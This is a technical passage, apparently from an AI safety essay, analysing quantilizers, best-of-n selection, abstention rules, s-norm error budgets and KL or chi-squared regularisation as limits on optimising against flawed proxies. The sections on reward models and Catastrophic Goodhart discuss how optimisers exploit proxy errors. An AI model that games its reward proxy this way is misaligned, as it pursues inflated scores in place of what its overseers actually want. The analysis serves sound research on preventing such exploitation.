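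*Best-of-n* selection is simpler. The agent takes n draws from the base distribution and chooses the one with the highest proxy score. It needs no threshold and always stops after n draws. The same commenter calls it almost as good as a quantilizer. No action can be more than n times as likely as it is under γ, because each of the n draws produces it with its base probability. Best-of-n therefore has the same cap on the ratio as a quantilizer with q = 1/n, but it puts some probability on lower-ranked actions. If scores are continuous, the quantilizer always chooses from the top 1/n of the base distribution, while best-of-n misses that group with probability (1 − 1/n)^n, which is about 37 per cent when n is large.

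In the four-action example, best-of-5 picks D about 23 per cent of the time, C 45 per cent, B 30 per cent and A 3 per cent. Its expected proxy score is about 7.73 and its largest ratio is about 4.52, so at k = 1 it guarantees about 3.21. The best choice is n = 7, which guarantees about 3.32, compared with 4.5 for the best quantilizer. "Almost as good" overstates how close this is, though best-of-7 guarantees more than the fair coin between C and D.

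### Is the randomness an artefact?

Another commenter on the same post asks why a quantilizer should randomise when it could always take the action at the 95th percentile. It does seem odd to choose randomly between actions that the agent believes have very different values. An agent worried about suspiciously high scores could take an action that scores slightly lower.

This objection is right for some kinds of uncertainty. In 2023 Jeremy Gillen's team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, studied cases in which the agent knows how the proxy's errors arise. In *AISC team report*, the proxy score is the true value plus random noise, and the agent knows the distribution of both. The agent can then use Bayes' rule to calculate the expected true value of an action from its score.

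In one of the team's cases, true values are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. The noise has mean 0, but its typical size varies from action to action, so a few actions have very noisy scores. An action with a score of 3 must have an error of at least 2.5, so its score is very weak evidence of its true value, and the agent's best guess is close to 0, the overall average. A moderately high score is much better evidence of a good action, so the expected true value rises with the score at first and then falls. In another case, errors cluster around −1, 0 and 1, and the expected true value rises and falls several times as the score increases.

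An agent with this knowledge should find the score with the highest expected true value and take an action with that score every time. If we know how the scores are distributed, this means always choosing a fixed percentile. Randomising over everything above a threshold would only mix in worse actions.

Taylor's agent has no such expected values, since it knows only that the average error is at most k. In the example, the 95th percentile falls at the boundary between C and D. Neither action guarantees more than 0 on its own, but a mixture of the two guarantees 4.5. If the agent always chooses the same action, the adversary can use its whole error budget against that action.

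*When to use quantilization* describes agents that maximise a weighted sum of the proxy score and a reward for resembling the demonstrations. These agents also tend to settle on one fixed action, so their losses are unbounded in a continuous action space. Under Taylor's budget, the best agent keeps every action above τ. Drawing from the 85th to the 95th percentile instead of the top tenth, as another commenter suggests, lowers the expected score and raises the ratios on the remaining actions.

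The case for randomising depends on how much the agent knows about where the errors are. If the errors fall on actions of similar score regardless of which one the agent will take, always choosing the action at a fixed percentile has the same expected hidden cost as drawing among those actions at random. The fixed choice relies on that assumption, whereas a random draw from the top of γ keeps the expected hidden cost within k/q however the errors fall, as long as they don't depend on the draw.

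The known-noise cases also require a lot of knowledge. *AISC team report* finds that the right choice can be very sensitive to the agent's prior beliefs about true values and errors. If these beliefs are wrong, the expected true value it calculates is also a proxy, and maximising it runs into Goodhart's law again. In the team's example, the scores of safe actions track their true values, and the scores of unsafe actions don't. An agent that could tell the two groups apart would avoid the unsafe actions, but one with mistaken beliefs about them may still choose an unsafe action because its score is high.

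The two sides disagree less than they seem to when actions have many dimensions. The same report considers a quantilizer near the best point of a smooth objective, with a roughly uniform base distribution. With many dimensions, most of the volume of the region it keeps lies near the edge, so nearly all its draws score close to the cut-off. With 1,000 dimensions, for example, more than 99 per cent of draws have a shortfall from the best possible score that is within 1 per cent of the largest allowed. Such an agent almost always chooses close to a fixed percentile, as the objectors want. It is still protected because it draws at random from a huge number of different actions with nearly that score.

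The agent has to take whichever action it draws. If it repeated the worst-case calculation for that action alone, with the full budget, neither C nor D would guarantee more than 0. An agent that reconsidered this way would never have a reason to act, although committing to the draw in advance guarantees 4.5 on average.

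## When the agent should do nothing

The best quantilizer guarantees τ, the threshold at which E_γ[max(g − τ, 0)] equals the error budget k. Doing nothing guarantees 0, so the agent should act when τ is above 0 and do nothing when it is below. The agent can check this without calculating τ, because τ is above 0 exactly when E_γ[max(g, 0)] is greater than k.

### The price of erasing every positive score

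The left side of the equation for τ falls as τ rises. If it is still above k when τ = 0, then τ has to be higher than 0 to bring it down to k. If it is already below k, then τ has to be negative. So the rule is

act if and only if E_γ[max(g, 0)] > k.

The quantity on the left is the average proxy score under the base distribution, with every negative score counted as 0. It is also the budget the adversary needs to erase every positive score, because lowering an action from g(x) to 0 uses γ(x) · g(x) of the budget. If the adversary's budget k is large enough, it can leave no action with a true value above 0, so no mixture of actions can be worth more than 0 either. If k is too small, the agent can draw from the base distribution restricted to the actions with positive scores. When these have a combined base probability of Q, the agent guarantees an expected true value of (E_γ[max(g, 0)] −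 k)/Q, which is more than the 0 it would get by doing nothing. Some other quantilizer may do better.

In the four-action example, the limit is 0.3 × 2 + 0.15 × 6 + 0.05 × 20 = 2.5. At k = 3 the threshold is τ = −1, because B, C and D exceed −1 by 3, 7 and 21, and 0.3 × 3 + 0.15 × 7 + 0.05 × 21 = 3. The agent can guarantee at most −1 by acting, so it abstains.

Action A doesn't affect the limit, whether its score is −2 or −2,000, because the agent never has to take it. An agent that could only copy the base distribution would have to give up sooner, at k = 1.5. Always taking D beats doing nothing only if k is below 1, always taking C only if k is below 0.9, and always taking B only if k is below 0.6. The overall limit is the sum of these three, 2.5, because the adversary has to use part of its allowed error separately to erase each action's value. A mixture of actions can therefore be worth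 taking even when each one alone is too risky.

The same addition makes the rule sensitive to rare actions with huge scores. If the base distribution also includes the earlier one-in-a-million action with a score of one million, the limit rises by 1 to about 3.5, so at k = 3 the agent now acts. Its best guarantee rises from −1 to about 1, but it takes the new action only about twice in a million draws. Almost every time, it takes B, C or D, which it would have refused before. The arithmetic is correct for an agent that cares only about averages, but most people would probably want to check the score of one million before relying on it.

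### All or nothing

The guarantee is linear in the probability of acting, so acting only some of the time is never strictly best, whatever the budget. At k = 2.5, the best guaranteed value is 0, and every probability of acting achieves it. But the best quantilizer has an expected value of at least 0 under every permitted true objective, and 5 if the proxy is exactly right, so an agent that is sure of k has a good reason to act at this limit. If it suspects that k is a little too low, it has a reason not to act, since each extra unit of budget lowers this quantilizer's guaranteed value by 2.

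The agent's behaviour therefore jumps at the limit, from always acting at k = 2.49 to never acting at k = 2.51, while its guarantee falls only from 0.02 to 0. A small mistake about k near the limit makes little difference in the worst case, but in better cases an agent that wrongly abstains can lose a lot, because it gives up everything it would have gained by acting on the proxy.

### Two situations that share a budget

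Partial abstention can be optimal when one error budget covers several situations. The following example is calculated from Taylor's definitions but doesn't appear in her post.

An agent is equally likely to face a familiar or an unfamiliar situation, and it knows which one it is in before it acts. In both, the proxy gives one action a score of 10 and all the others 0. People take the high-scoring action half the time in the familiar situation and a tenth of the time in the unfamiliar one. The proxy's average error, over both situations and over what people do in them, is at most 1. The adversary can divide this error between the situations in any way, after it sees how often the agent acts in each.

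The adversary again looks for the highest ratio of the agent's probability to the base probability, but the agent's probability now includes its chance of acting. If the agent always takes the good-looking action in the familiar situation, the ratio there is 1/0.5 = 2. In the unfamiliar situation, the ratio is 10 times the chance that the agent acts. The table shows the effect of raising that chance while the agent always acts in the familiar situation.

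| Chance of acting in the unfamiliar situation | Largest ratio | Expected proxy score | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Acting in the unfamiliar situation with a probability of up to 0.2 raises the expected score without raising the largest ratio, which the familiar situation already sets at 2. Beyond 0.2, each additional 0.1 adds 0.5 to the expected score but raises the largest ratio by 1, which lets the adversary subtract another 1. Capping the ratio below 2 would also lower the guarantee, because the agent would have to act less in both situations. Each unit taken off the cap would reduce the expected score by 3 and the adversary's subtraction by only 1. The best guarantee is therefore 4.

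The agent can't average more than 4 against the adversary's best reply. The adversary uses half its budget to lower the good-looking action to 0 in the unfamiliar situation, and the other half to lower the one in the familiar situation from 10 to 8. With these true values, acting in the unfamiliar situation neither helps nor hurts the agent. It acts there exactly one time in five because acting more often would give the adversary a reason to move the rest of its budget to that situation.

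The earlier argument for always or never acting fails here because the agent has two probabilities of acting. A single probability scales everything equally, so it can't change which of the adversary's choices is worst for the agent. Changing one of two probabilities can change which situation is the better target. If each situation had its own budget of 1, the adversary couldn't move budget between them. The agent would again do best by always or never acting in each situation, and the two options would tie in the unfamiliar one.

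In this example the agent could also fill the remaining 80 per cent with actions that score 0, since their ratios stay below 2 and a score of 0 does no harm. If those actions scored even slightly below 0, doing nothing would be strictly better.

### What other decision rules would do

Suppose there is only one action besides doing nothing. Its proxy score is g, and its true value f can be anywhere from g − k to g + k. If g is between −k and k, the action could be good or bad. For example, if g = 1 and k = 2, f is between −1 and 3.

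A max-min agent abstains because the worst case is −1. It would still abstain if the best case were 3,000, since it gives no weight to the gains it might miss.

*Regret*, the shortfall from the best available choice, counts missed gains as well as losses. A *minimax regret* rule minimizes the largest possible regret. *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples* (Guggenberger, Mehta and Pavlov, 2023) studies such rules for a decision-maker who must decide whether to apply a treatment and may do so with any probability.

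For the single action, suppose the agent acts with probability a. If the action is truly bad, the agent regrets the times it acted, and the most this can cost is a(k − g). If the action is truly good, it regrets the times it did nothing, which can cost up to (1 − a)(g + k). Raising a increases the possible regret from acting and reduces the possible regret from doing nothing, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. This gives

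a = (g + k)/(2k),

which is 0.75 for g = 1 and k = 2.

A Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to the possible values of f and acts if the expected value is positive. If it thinks every value from −1 to 3 is equally likely, it expects 1 and always acts. If it thinks only the two extremes are possible, it acts as long as it puts the chance of −1 below 75 per cent. It has no reason to randomise except in a tie. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) attributes this to average utility being linear in the agent's probabilities.

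| Rule | Chance of acting | Worst-case value | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Minimax regret | 0.75 | −0.75 | 0.75 |
| Bayesian, all values equally likely | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Other rules fall between the Bayesian rule and max-min. Simeone describes an agent that judges an action by the value it will reach or exceed with a chosen probability. If all values from −1 to 3 are equally likely, an agent that requires 70 per cent confidence acts, because the action has a 70 per cent chance of being worth at least 0.2. An agent that requires 90 per cent confidence abstains, because at that level the guaranteed value falls to −0.6. Simeone proves that such an agent can get the same result by planning for the worst case within a suitably chosen set that contains the truth with the required probability. It is then a max-min agent that ignores some of the possibilities. Taylor's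 agent can't choose such a set because it has no probabilities.

Minimax regret has some odd results of its own. With g = −1 and k = 2, it acts a quarter of the time even though its only evidence is that the action is harmful. It can also switch between never and always acting as abruptly as max-min. Guggenberger and colleagues study decision-makers who care about a quantile of the outcomes, such as the median, where outcomes range from 0 to 1. In one case, the decision-maker knows this quantile for untreated people and has a sample of outcomes only for the treatment. If the known quantile is above 0.5, the only minimax regret rule is never to treat, whatever the sample shows. If it is below 0.5, always treating is optimal.

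Guggenberger and colleagues also explain why economists who study treatment choice often avoid max-min. If the worst possible outcome could occur both with and without treatment, every rule has the same worst case, and max-min can't rank them. In Taylor's problem, the adversary can't change the value of doing nothing, so max-min gives an answer, but that answer depends heavily on that value being right.

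### Is doing nothing really worth 0?

An agent can often leave a task alone without doing any harm if it hasn't started, but it may not be able to if it is halfway through. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) discuss comparing a robot's effects with those of a passive policy, and point out that suddenly stopping may be far from passive if the robot is carrying a heavy box.

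Suppose the four actions are different ways for a controller to finish moving a load, with scores measured against never having started. It begins with an error budget k of 2, which lets it guarantee an average score of at least 1. Halfway through, it learns that its proxy is less reliable than it thought, with k actually 3. The best average it can now guarantee by carrying on is −1, so it stops, following Taylor's rule. But if stopping drops the load, the controller has chosen a certain score of, say, −5 over an average of at least −1.

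The repair is easy when the agent knows what stopping is worth. If that value is b, the agent should act when τ is above b, which is the same as

E_γ[max(g − b, 0)] > k.

With b = −5, the left side is 6.5, so the controller should carry on at k = 3. The correction can also favor doing nothing. If b were 5, the left side would be 0.15 × 1 + 0.05 × 15 = 0.9, and the agent should do nothing even at k = 1, where the best quantilizer guarantees 4.5.

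If the agent knows only a range for the value of stopping, and the adversary can choose any value in that range without using its budget, then b is the lowest value in the range. The choice is still all or nothing because the guarantee is a weighted average of τ and b.

The problem is harder if stopping is another action that the proxy has to score. Stopping then needs a base probability, and its error counts toward k like any other action's. For example, people who move heavy loads rarely let go halfway, so the base distribution may give letting go a probability of 0. The adversary can then make letting go arbitrarily bad without adding to the average error, which leaves no safe way to stop. The agent can only choose the best quantilizer, whose guarantee may be negative.

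Simeone suggests two other ways to build the value of abstention into the problem. A designer might penalize the agent for abstaining or, if the agent hands the decision to a person or a larger model, count the value of what that person or model does. The second method seems more realistic for most real systems, where somebody still has to make the decision after the agent declines.

### Falling back on a default

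Amodei and colleagues suggest replacing the passive action with a policy that is known to be safe, though not the best, and improving on it from there. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) does something like this for a scoring system that helps judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, decide whether to release people before trial. The system applies fixed rules to nine risk factors, such as age and past convictions, so there are no records of what would have happened if the same person had received a different score. Taylor's agent has the same difficulty with actions that people never take.

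They deal with it by assuming that the unknown outcomes have some structure, for example that similar people respond similarly. They collect every model that fits both the assumption and the data, and choose the policy with the best worst case among them. They know the existing policy's value from the records, so it is the same under every model. This makes max-min in their problem equivalent to minimising worst-case regret against the existing policy. Taylor's rule has the same property when the benchmark is doing nothing. Regret in the single-action example was different because it was measured against the best choice in hindsight.

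*Supplemental Appendix to "Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation"* proves that the new policy can't do worse than the existing one if the existing policy is one of the options and the true model is in the set. The existing policy's true value equals its worst-case value. The new policy's worst-case value is at least that high, and its true value is at least as high as its worst-case value.

In an artificial example, the existing policy treats everyone at level 10 or above on some scale, and the best policy would treat everyone. The cautious method extends treatment only down to level 4, because below that the assumption no longer guarantees a benefit. This raises welfare by 2.5 per cent, compared with 4.2 per cent for the best policy. With the Wisconsin data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that they could safely classify more people as low risk if they gave a new violent crime a low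 enough weight. When that weight was high, their method kept the existing scoring rule. For the overall recommendation on bail, the data from 1,891 cases were too noisy to justify any change.

A default whose exact value is unknown can also change what Taylor's agent should do. Suppose a person will act as usual if the agent declines, so the alternative to acting is a draw from γ. The following calculation, like the one with two situations, is new and follows from the definitions. The adversary now tries to make the agent do badly compared with the person, and errors in both directions can help it, because underrating an action matters if the person takes it more often than the agent does. Each unit of the average error allowance used on an action x changes the agent's value relative to the person's by up to |p(x)/γ(x) − 1|.

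Suppose k = 3 and the quantilizer draws from the top half of the base distribution. Its ratios are 2 on B, C and D and 0 on A. Each differs from 1 by 1, so the adversary can change the comparison by at most 3. The quantilizer's expected proxy score is 5 and the person's is 1.5, a lead of 3.5. The agent is therefore guaranteed to beat the person by at least 0.5 on average, even though its guaranteed value is −1. It should act if a person would otherwise act as usual, but not if nothing would otherwise happen.

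Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning with Abstention*, use abstention to decide where a new policy should replace an old one. Their learner chooses between two treatments for each person, or abstains. The reward for abstaining is the average of the two outcomes plus a small bonus, so it depends on the treatments and is not fixed at 0. The learner uses half its data to find the policy that seems best and all the policies that do nearly as well. Cases where one of these near-best policies disagrees with the apparent best become candidates for abstention. The learner then uses the other half of the data to choose among the resulting policies.

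To improve safely on an existing policy, Sawarni and colleagues use that policy's choice wherever their method abstains, then test the combined policy on data they have set aside. They adopt it only if they are confident it is better. In more than 2,000 simulated runs, the rate of wrongly declared improvements stayed at or below 5 per cent. With 1,000 or more data points, their method found improvements more often than the alternatives they tried. With 500 or fewer, it did worse than testing the policy that looked best.

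They also derive the bonus from a worst case. Suppose outcomes may have shifted by up to a distance of α since the data were collected. An adversary can lower a policy's value by α wherever the policy commits to one treatment, but only by α/2 wherever it tosses a fair coin between the two. The policy with the best worst case therefore maximises the abstention objective with a bonus of α/2. Taylor's agent gets the same protection from randomising, but here the learner uses the coin toss in place of abstention.

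An agent that repeatedly falls back may also never find out whether it needed to. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent that repeatedly decides whether to act. Abstaining always gives a payoff of 0 and doesn't reveal what the payoff from acting would have been. The payoff from acting is at most 1 and can be arbitrarily low, but it can't change too quickly between similar inputs. They also assume that acting is worthwhile on the most familiar input.

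Liaw and Plaut prove that an agent which always acts on its first input, however unfamiliar, can have infinite expected regret. But a cautious agent can also do badly if every input is very far from what it knows. Acting even once could be ruinous, while never acting could mean missing a gain every time, so no algorithm can guarantee that its average regret per decision shrinks towards 0.

Their own algorithm abstains on every input beyond a certain distance from the familiar one. Within that distance, it acts unless the evidence already shows that acting is harmful. Taylor's agent, by contrast, acts only if it has a guarantee that acting is worthwhile, because it decides only once and can't use anything it might learn.

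An agent with access to people can hand them control when it would otherwise have to abstain. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes such an agent, which lets human mentors act whenever its estimate of the value it can achieve falls to −1 or below. If one of its parameters is set high enough, the agent's optimising part is never the first to take an action of any given simple kind.

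## Other ways to measure the proxy's error

Taylor's budget limits only the plain average of the proxy's errors, so an error of 1,000 on one action in a thousand counts the same as an error of 1 on every action. An agent that knows its proxy makes no such large errors can safely optimise harder, but it needs a different error measure to express this. The *root-mean-square* (RMS) error, for example, squares each error, averages the squares under γ and takes the square root. A proxy that is wrong by 1 on every action still has an error of 1, but a proxy that is wrong by 1,000 on one action in a thousand has an error of about 32.

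### The ball theorem

Diffractor's ball theorem covers a whole family of such measures. For any exponent s of at least 1, the *s-norm* of the error is

(E_γ[|g − f|^s])^(1/s).

With s = 1 this is Taylor's average, and with s = 2 it is the RMS error. As s grows, it approaches the largest error on any action that γ ever takes. (Mathematicians usually write p for the exponent and speak of Lp norms, but p is the action distribution here.) The "ball" is the set of true objectives within distance k of the proxy.

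If the budget limits the s-norm to k, the guaranteed value of p is

V(p) = E_p[g] − k · (E_γ[(p/γ)^t])^(1/t), where 1/s + 1/t = 1.

The penalty is still k times a measure of how large the probability ratios are, but the measure depends on s. With s = 1, t is infinite and the penalty uses the largest ratio, as before. With s = 2, t = 2 and the penalty uses the root mean square of the ratio. With s infinite, t = 1 and the penalty uses the average ratio. This average is 1 for every distribution that puts probability only where γ does, so the penalty is k for all of them.

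The best action distribution is

p(x) proportional to γ(x) · max(g(x) − b, 0)^(s − 1),

for some threshold b. When s = 1, the exponent is 0, so all the actions above b keep their relative base probabilities and the agent is a quantilizer. When s = 2, the weights rise linearly above b, so an action three times as far above the threshold gets three times the boost. As s goes to infinity, the top action swamps the rest and the agent simply maximises the proxy. Even then it must stay within γ's support, meaning the actions to which γ gives positive probability.

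*Infrafunctions Proofs* argues for this distribution only at what it calls "a physics level of rigor". If the best p uses two actions, moving a sliver of probability from one to the other can't raise the guarantee, so a little extra probability must be worth the same on both. For finite s, we can check the result exactly with the argument that worked for quantilizers. Choose b so that

(E_γ[max(g − b, 0)^s])^(1/s) = k.

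The budget then lets the adversary lower every action above b to exactly b, so no action distribution can guarantee more than b. Let c be the hidden costs that do this. The agent's probabilities are proportional to γ · c^(s − 1), so by Hölder's inequality no other hidden costs within the budget lower this agent's expected value more than c does. Under c, every action it takes is worth b, so the agent guarantees b, and the threshold is again the best guaranteed value.

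### The four actions with a root-mean-square budget

Take s = 2 and k = 3.5. If the threshold lies between B's score of 2 and C's score of 6, only C and D exceed it, and the equation becomes

0.15 × (6 − b)² + 0.05 × (20 − b)² = 3.5² = 12.25.

The solution is b ≈ 4.55. C's proxy score exceeds this by about 1.45 and D's by about 15.45. Multiplying these excesses by the base probabilities gives 0.217 and 0.772, and scaling the results to add up to 1 gives C a probability of about 22 per cent and D about 78 per cent. The expected proxy score is 16.92, and subtracting the penalty of 3.5 × 3.54 ≈ 12.37 leaves a guarantee of 4.55.

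This budget is roughly comparable to the plain budget of 1, under which the adversary lowered C and D to 4.5, because those errors have an RMS of 3.51. The adversary therefore makes almost the same choice in both cases, but the agent now takes D 78 per cent of the time instead of 25 per cent, because the adversary could gain less by concentrating on D. It could lower D by 20 with the plain budget, well beyond the 15.5 it actually uses, but by at most 15.65 with the RMS budget, hardly more than it already does. Always taking D now guarantees 4.35, only slightly less than the best mixture, whereas under the plain budget it guarantees 0.

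The table lists several exponents, each with a budget just large enough for the adversary to lower C and D to 4.5. The best guarantee is 4.5 in every row.

| Exponent s | Budget k | Chance of C | Chance of D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 | 2.23 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 3.51 | 0.225 | 0.775 |
| 3 | 5.72 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Infinite | 15.5 | 0 | 1 |

An agent that relies on the wrong row can lose most of its guarantee. The mixture with 78 per cent on D guarantees only about 1.32 if we know only that the plain average is at most 1. The mixture with 25 per cent on D guarantees about 1.67 under the RMS budget of 3.5, so too much caution also lowers the guarantee.

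The largest error the budget allows for a single action x is k/γ(x)^(1/s). If the action has a base probability of one in a million, this is a million times k under the plain average (s = 1), a thousand times k under the RMS (s = 2) and just k when s is infinite. Someone who adopts the RMS measure is therefore making a strong claim about rare actions, and few tests on ordinary behaviour would reveal whether it's true.

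### When to act under these measures

The rule for doing nothing carries over, by the same argument as for Taylor's budget. The agent should act if and only if

(E_γ[max(g, 0)^s])^(1/s) > k.

In the example, the agent acts for budgets up to 2.5 when s = 1, about 5.16 when s = 2 and 20 when s is infinite. These limits are on different scales, but a rare action can affect one much more than another. Adding the earlier one-in-a-million action with a score of one million raises the limit by only 1 when s = 1, but from about 5 to about 1,000 when s = 2.

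With an RMS budget of 500, the agent would take this strange action every time. The largest permitted error on it is 500 × 1,000 = 500,000, so the agent is guaranteed at least 500,000. Taylor's agent, with a plain budget of 3, almost never takes the same action. Both agents calculate correctly, so which one chooses better depends on whether the RMS bound holds for actions this strange.

### The same rule in language models

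Researchers working on language models have arrived at the s = 2 rule from another direction. In their setting, a reference model proposes responses and a learned reward model scores them. Huang and colleagues, in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), give each response the probability

reference probability × max((reward − λ)/β, 0),

where β is a parameter and λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the exact solution when the agent maximises its expected reward minus a penalty based on the *chi-squared divergence*, which is the average squared probability ratio minus 1. In the four-action case, setting β to about 0.99 gives the same 22 and 78 per cent.

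*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proves that the chi-squared divergence limits how much less accurate a reward model can be on another policy's responses than on the reference model's own, which explains the choice of penalty. Huang and colleagues also set the penalty's strength separately from the number of samples, so drawing more samples doesn't make the results worse. Best-of-n selection doesn't separate the two, and in the four-action example its guarantee peaks at n = 7 and then falls.

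Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, object to squared error because doubling every score from a reward model changes the error but not best-of-n's choices. They also doubt that the numerical values of rewards mean much, because people usually supply only comparisons between pairs of responses. They propose drawing two responses from the reference model and measuring how often the reward model and the true reward rank them differently. A tie under only one of the two counts as half a disagreement.

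By this measure, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal for *win rate*, the chance of beating a response drawn from the reference model. Too large an n still leads the agent to exploit errors in the reward model, so Sriraman and Block add a penalty on probability that exceeds a fixed multiple of the reference probability, similar to a quantilizer's cap. They prove that the chi-squared method can do arbitrarily worse than theirs on win rate.

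Counting disagreements suits a chatbot that people judge by comparison, but not Taylor's problem. Suppose D is truly the worst of the four actions. The proxy is then wrong about every pair of D and another action, which is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5 per cent of pairs, whether D is worth −3 or −1,000,000. Sriraman and Block acknowledge that a small pairwise error doesn't ensure a small loss in expected reward. Pairwise error also gives no way to decide whether acting beats doing nothing, which requires a value and not just a rank.

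### Every concave score has an adversary

Diffractor calls a set of possible objectives, judged by the worst one, an *infrafunction*. An ordinary function scores a distribution over actions by its average, so randomising never beats the best single action. With an infrafunction, the score is the lowest average under any objective in the set. This score is *concave*, meaning that a mixture of two distributions scores at least the weighted average of their scores, so randomising can be strictly better than any single action.

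*Infrafunctions Proofs* shows that the converse also holds. Any concave way of scoring action distributions, given a mild continuity condition, is the worst case over some closed and convex set of objectives. So an agent that maximises its expected score minus almost any sensible penalty for departing from γ is optimal against some adversary, which means that worst-case optimality alone is little reason to favour a particular penalty. To choose between penalties, we have to ask which adversary has powers that resemble the errors we expect.

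Some familiar rules don't correspond to an obvious adversary. Diffractor didn't know what kind of uncertainty would make an agent use *softmax*, which weights each action by an exponential function of its score. An earlier paper comes very close to answering this.

### An adversary that pays an exponential price

Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, study an agent that maximises

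E_p[g] − (1/β) · KL(p‖γ), where KL(p‖γ) = Σ p(x) · log[p(x)/γ(x)].

The second term contains the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which averages the logarithm of the probability ratio over the agent's own actions. The best distribution is proportional to γ(x) · e^(βg(x)), which is softmax weighted by the base distribution. The agent copies γ when β is near 0 and nearly always takes the action with the highest g(x) when β is very large.

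Ortega and Lee show that this agent behaves as if it were playing against an imaginary adversary. The agent chooses p, and the adversary then subtracts an amount C(x) from each action's score. The adversary has no fixed budget, but its choice also adds Σ γ(x) · e^(βC(x)) to the agent's objective. Because this term grows exponentially with C(x), the adversary's best C(x) grows only with the logarithm of p(x)/γ(x). At the solution, every action has the same score after the subtraction. Taylor's adversary equalizes only the scores of actions above the threshold, so her agent never takes the others, while the softmax agent keeps some chance of taking every action that has positive probability under γ.

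They derive this with the Legendre–Fenchel transform, a standard way to turn a convex function into a partner function. The method also works for other penalties. If the agent has no penalty, the adversary is powerless. If the adversary's price is a power of the cost, the agent's penalty is also a power, and the two exponents are related as Diffractor's s and t are.

The KL agent can also be put in Taylor's terms, by replacing the price with a budget. A short calculation shows that its objective is exactly the worst case over all true objectives f = g − c with

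E_γ[e^(βc)] ≤ 1.

Here c can be negative, and underestimates help the adversary because they lower the average error and so allow larger overestimates of other actions. Taylor's first simplification, which discards underestimates, therefore fails. With β = 0.2 in the four-action case, the agent takes D about 68 per cent of the time, C 12 per cent, B 11 per cent and A 8 per cent. In its worst case all four actions are worth about 6.94, including A, which the proxy values at −2. Planning for such a large underestimate is odd if we are mainly worried about overestimates.

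This budget also shows how much the KL agent relies on high scores, because the agent assumes the proxy overrates an action x by at most (1/β) · log(1/γ(x)). For an action with a base probability of one in a million, that limit is about 13.8/β, compared with 1,000k under the RMS budget and 1,000,000k under Taylor's. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) makes a similar comparison for language models. A KL penalty reweights the reference policy exponentially, while the more pessimistic chi-squared penalty reweights it linearly. The paper also cites work arguing that a KL penalty can be too weak to prevent reward hacking reliably.

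### When extreme errors are too common

Assuming that errors grow only with the logarithm of their rarity is reasonable if the errors have a *light tail*, meaning that their probability shrinks at least exponentially with their size. The assumption is false for errors with a *heavy tail*, whose probability shrinks more slowly than any exponential. If overestimates have a heavy tail, the average of e^(βc) is infinite for every positive β.

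*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns to earn a high reward from an imperfect reward model, usually with a KL penalty for moving away from a base model. The paper proves that if the reward model's error has a light tail, the best policies achieve arbitrarily high true utility as the KL penalty gets weaker. When the tail is heavy, some policies achieve arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base model.

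Suppose an agent copies γ 99 per cent of the time. The other 1 per cent of the time, it takes an action that has a base probability of one in a million, a proxy score of a million and a true value of 0. The agent's expected proxy score rises by about 10,000, and its expected true value hardly changes. Its KL divergence from γ is only about 0.08. The best quantilizer in the four-action case, with q = 0.2, has a KL divergence of log 5, or about 1.61, which is roughly twenty times as much. By this measure, the agent misled by the proxy's error is much closer to normal behaviour than the quantilizer is.

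Its largest probability ratio is about 10,000, so a cap on the ratio would stop it. With a cap of 1/q = 5, the agent can take the suspicious action at most five times in a million, which limits the expected error from that action to 5. The earlier limit of k/q on the agent's expected error holds for both heavy and light tails, provided the average error under γ is finite. Some tails are so heavy that it isn't, and then no finite k is correct.

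How much this matters in practice depends on the tails of real reward models. Kwa and colleagues adapted a discrete optimisation method to measure them and found them consistent with light-tailed error. So their theorem doesn't show that KL penalties had already failed for the reward models of 2024. But they worry that heavy tails are common in real applications and that future sources of reward may have them.

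### When the highest scores are the least reliable

The s-norm rules all keep every action above the threshold, including the highest-scoring ones, because an overestimate of a given size uses the same amount of the adversary's error budget on any two equally common actions. But if the proxy becomes unreliable more quickly as scores rise, dropping the highest-scoring actions can improve the result.

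Jeremy Gillen worked out a version of the problem in which this happens. His agent has a probability distribution over each option's true value instead of a single score. The bound is on the average, under γ, of the negative logarithm of the probability density the agent assigned to the true value. The adversary uses a lot of the allowance to move an option's value even a little when the agent's distribution for it is narrow, but can lower the value a long way using little of the allowance when the distribution is wide. In some of the toy cases Gillen solved numerically, the best policy was exactly a quantilizer, but in others it left out the highest estimates because they were too noisy.

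A simplified version with the four actions shows why. The plain budget is still k = 1, but D's score could also be too high by up to 19.5 without using any of that budget. In the worst case, D then starts at 0.5 instead of 20. The best threshold is about 1.11, which is below B's and C's scores but above D's. The agent therefore takes B two-thirds of the time, C one-third, and D never, although D still has by far the highest proxy score.

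This agent is still a quantilizer, except that it ranks actions by the lowest value they could have before the adversary uses its budget. A commenter gave a general argument for the same pattern in Gillen's problem. If the best policy weren't a subset of γ with the same relative probabilities, the agent could improve it by moving probability from its worst option to a better one that was still below the cap. Gillen agreed, and added that the lower bounds in his problem change with the policy, so the agent can't use a fixed ranking of the options.

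### Costs that a learner could find

All these adversaries can single out one action from millions of near-identical ones and put all the allowed error on it. A comment on Taylor's 2015 post suggests preventing this. Paul Christiano very probably wrote the comment, since a reply to it mentions the commenter's post on mimicry, and Christiano wrote *Against mimicry*.

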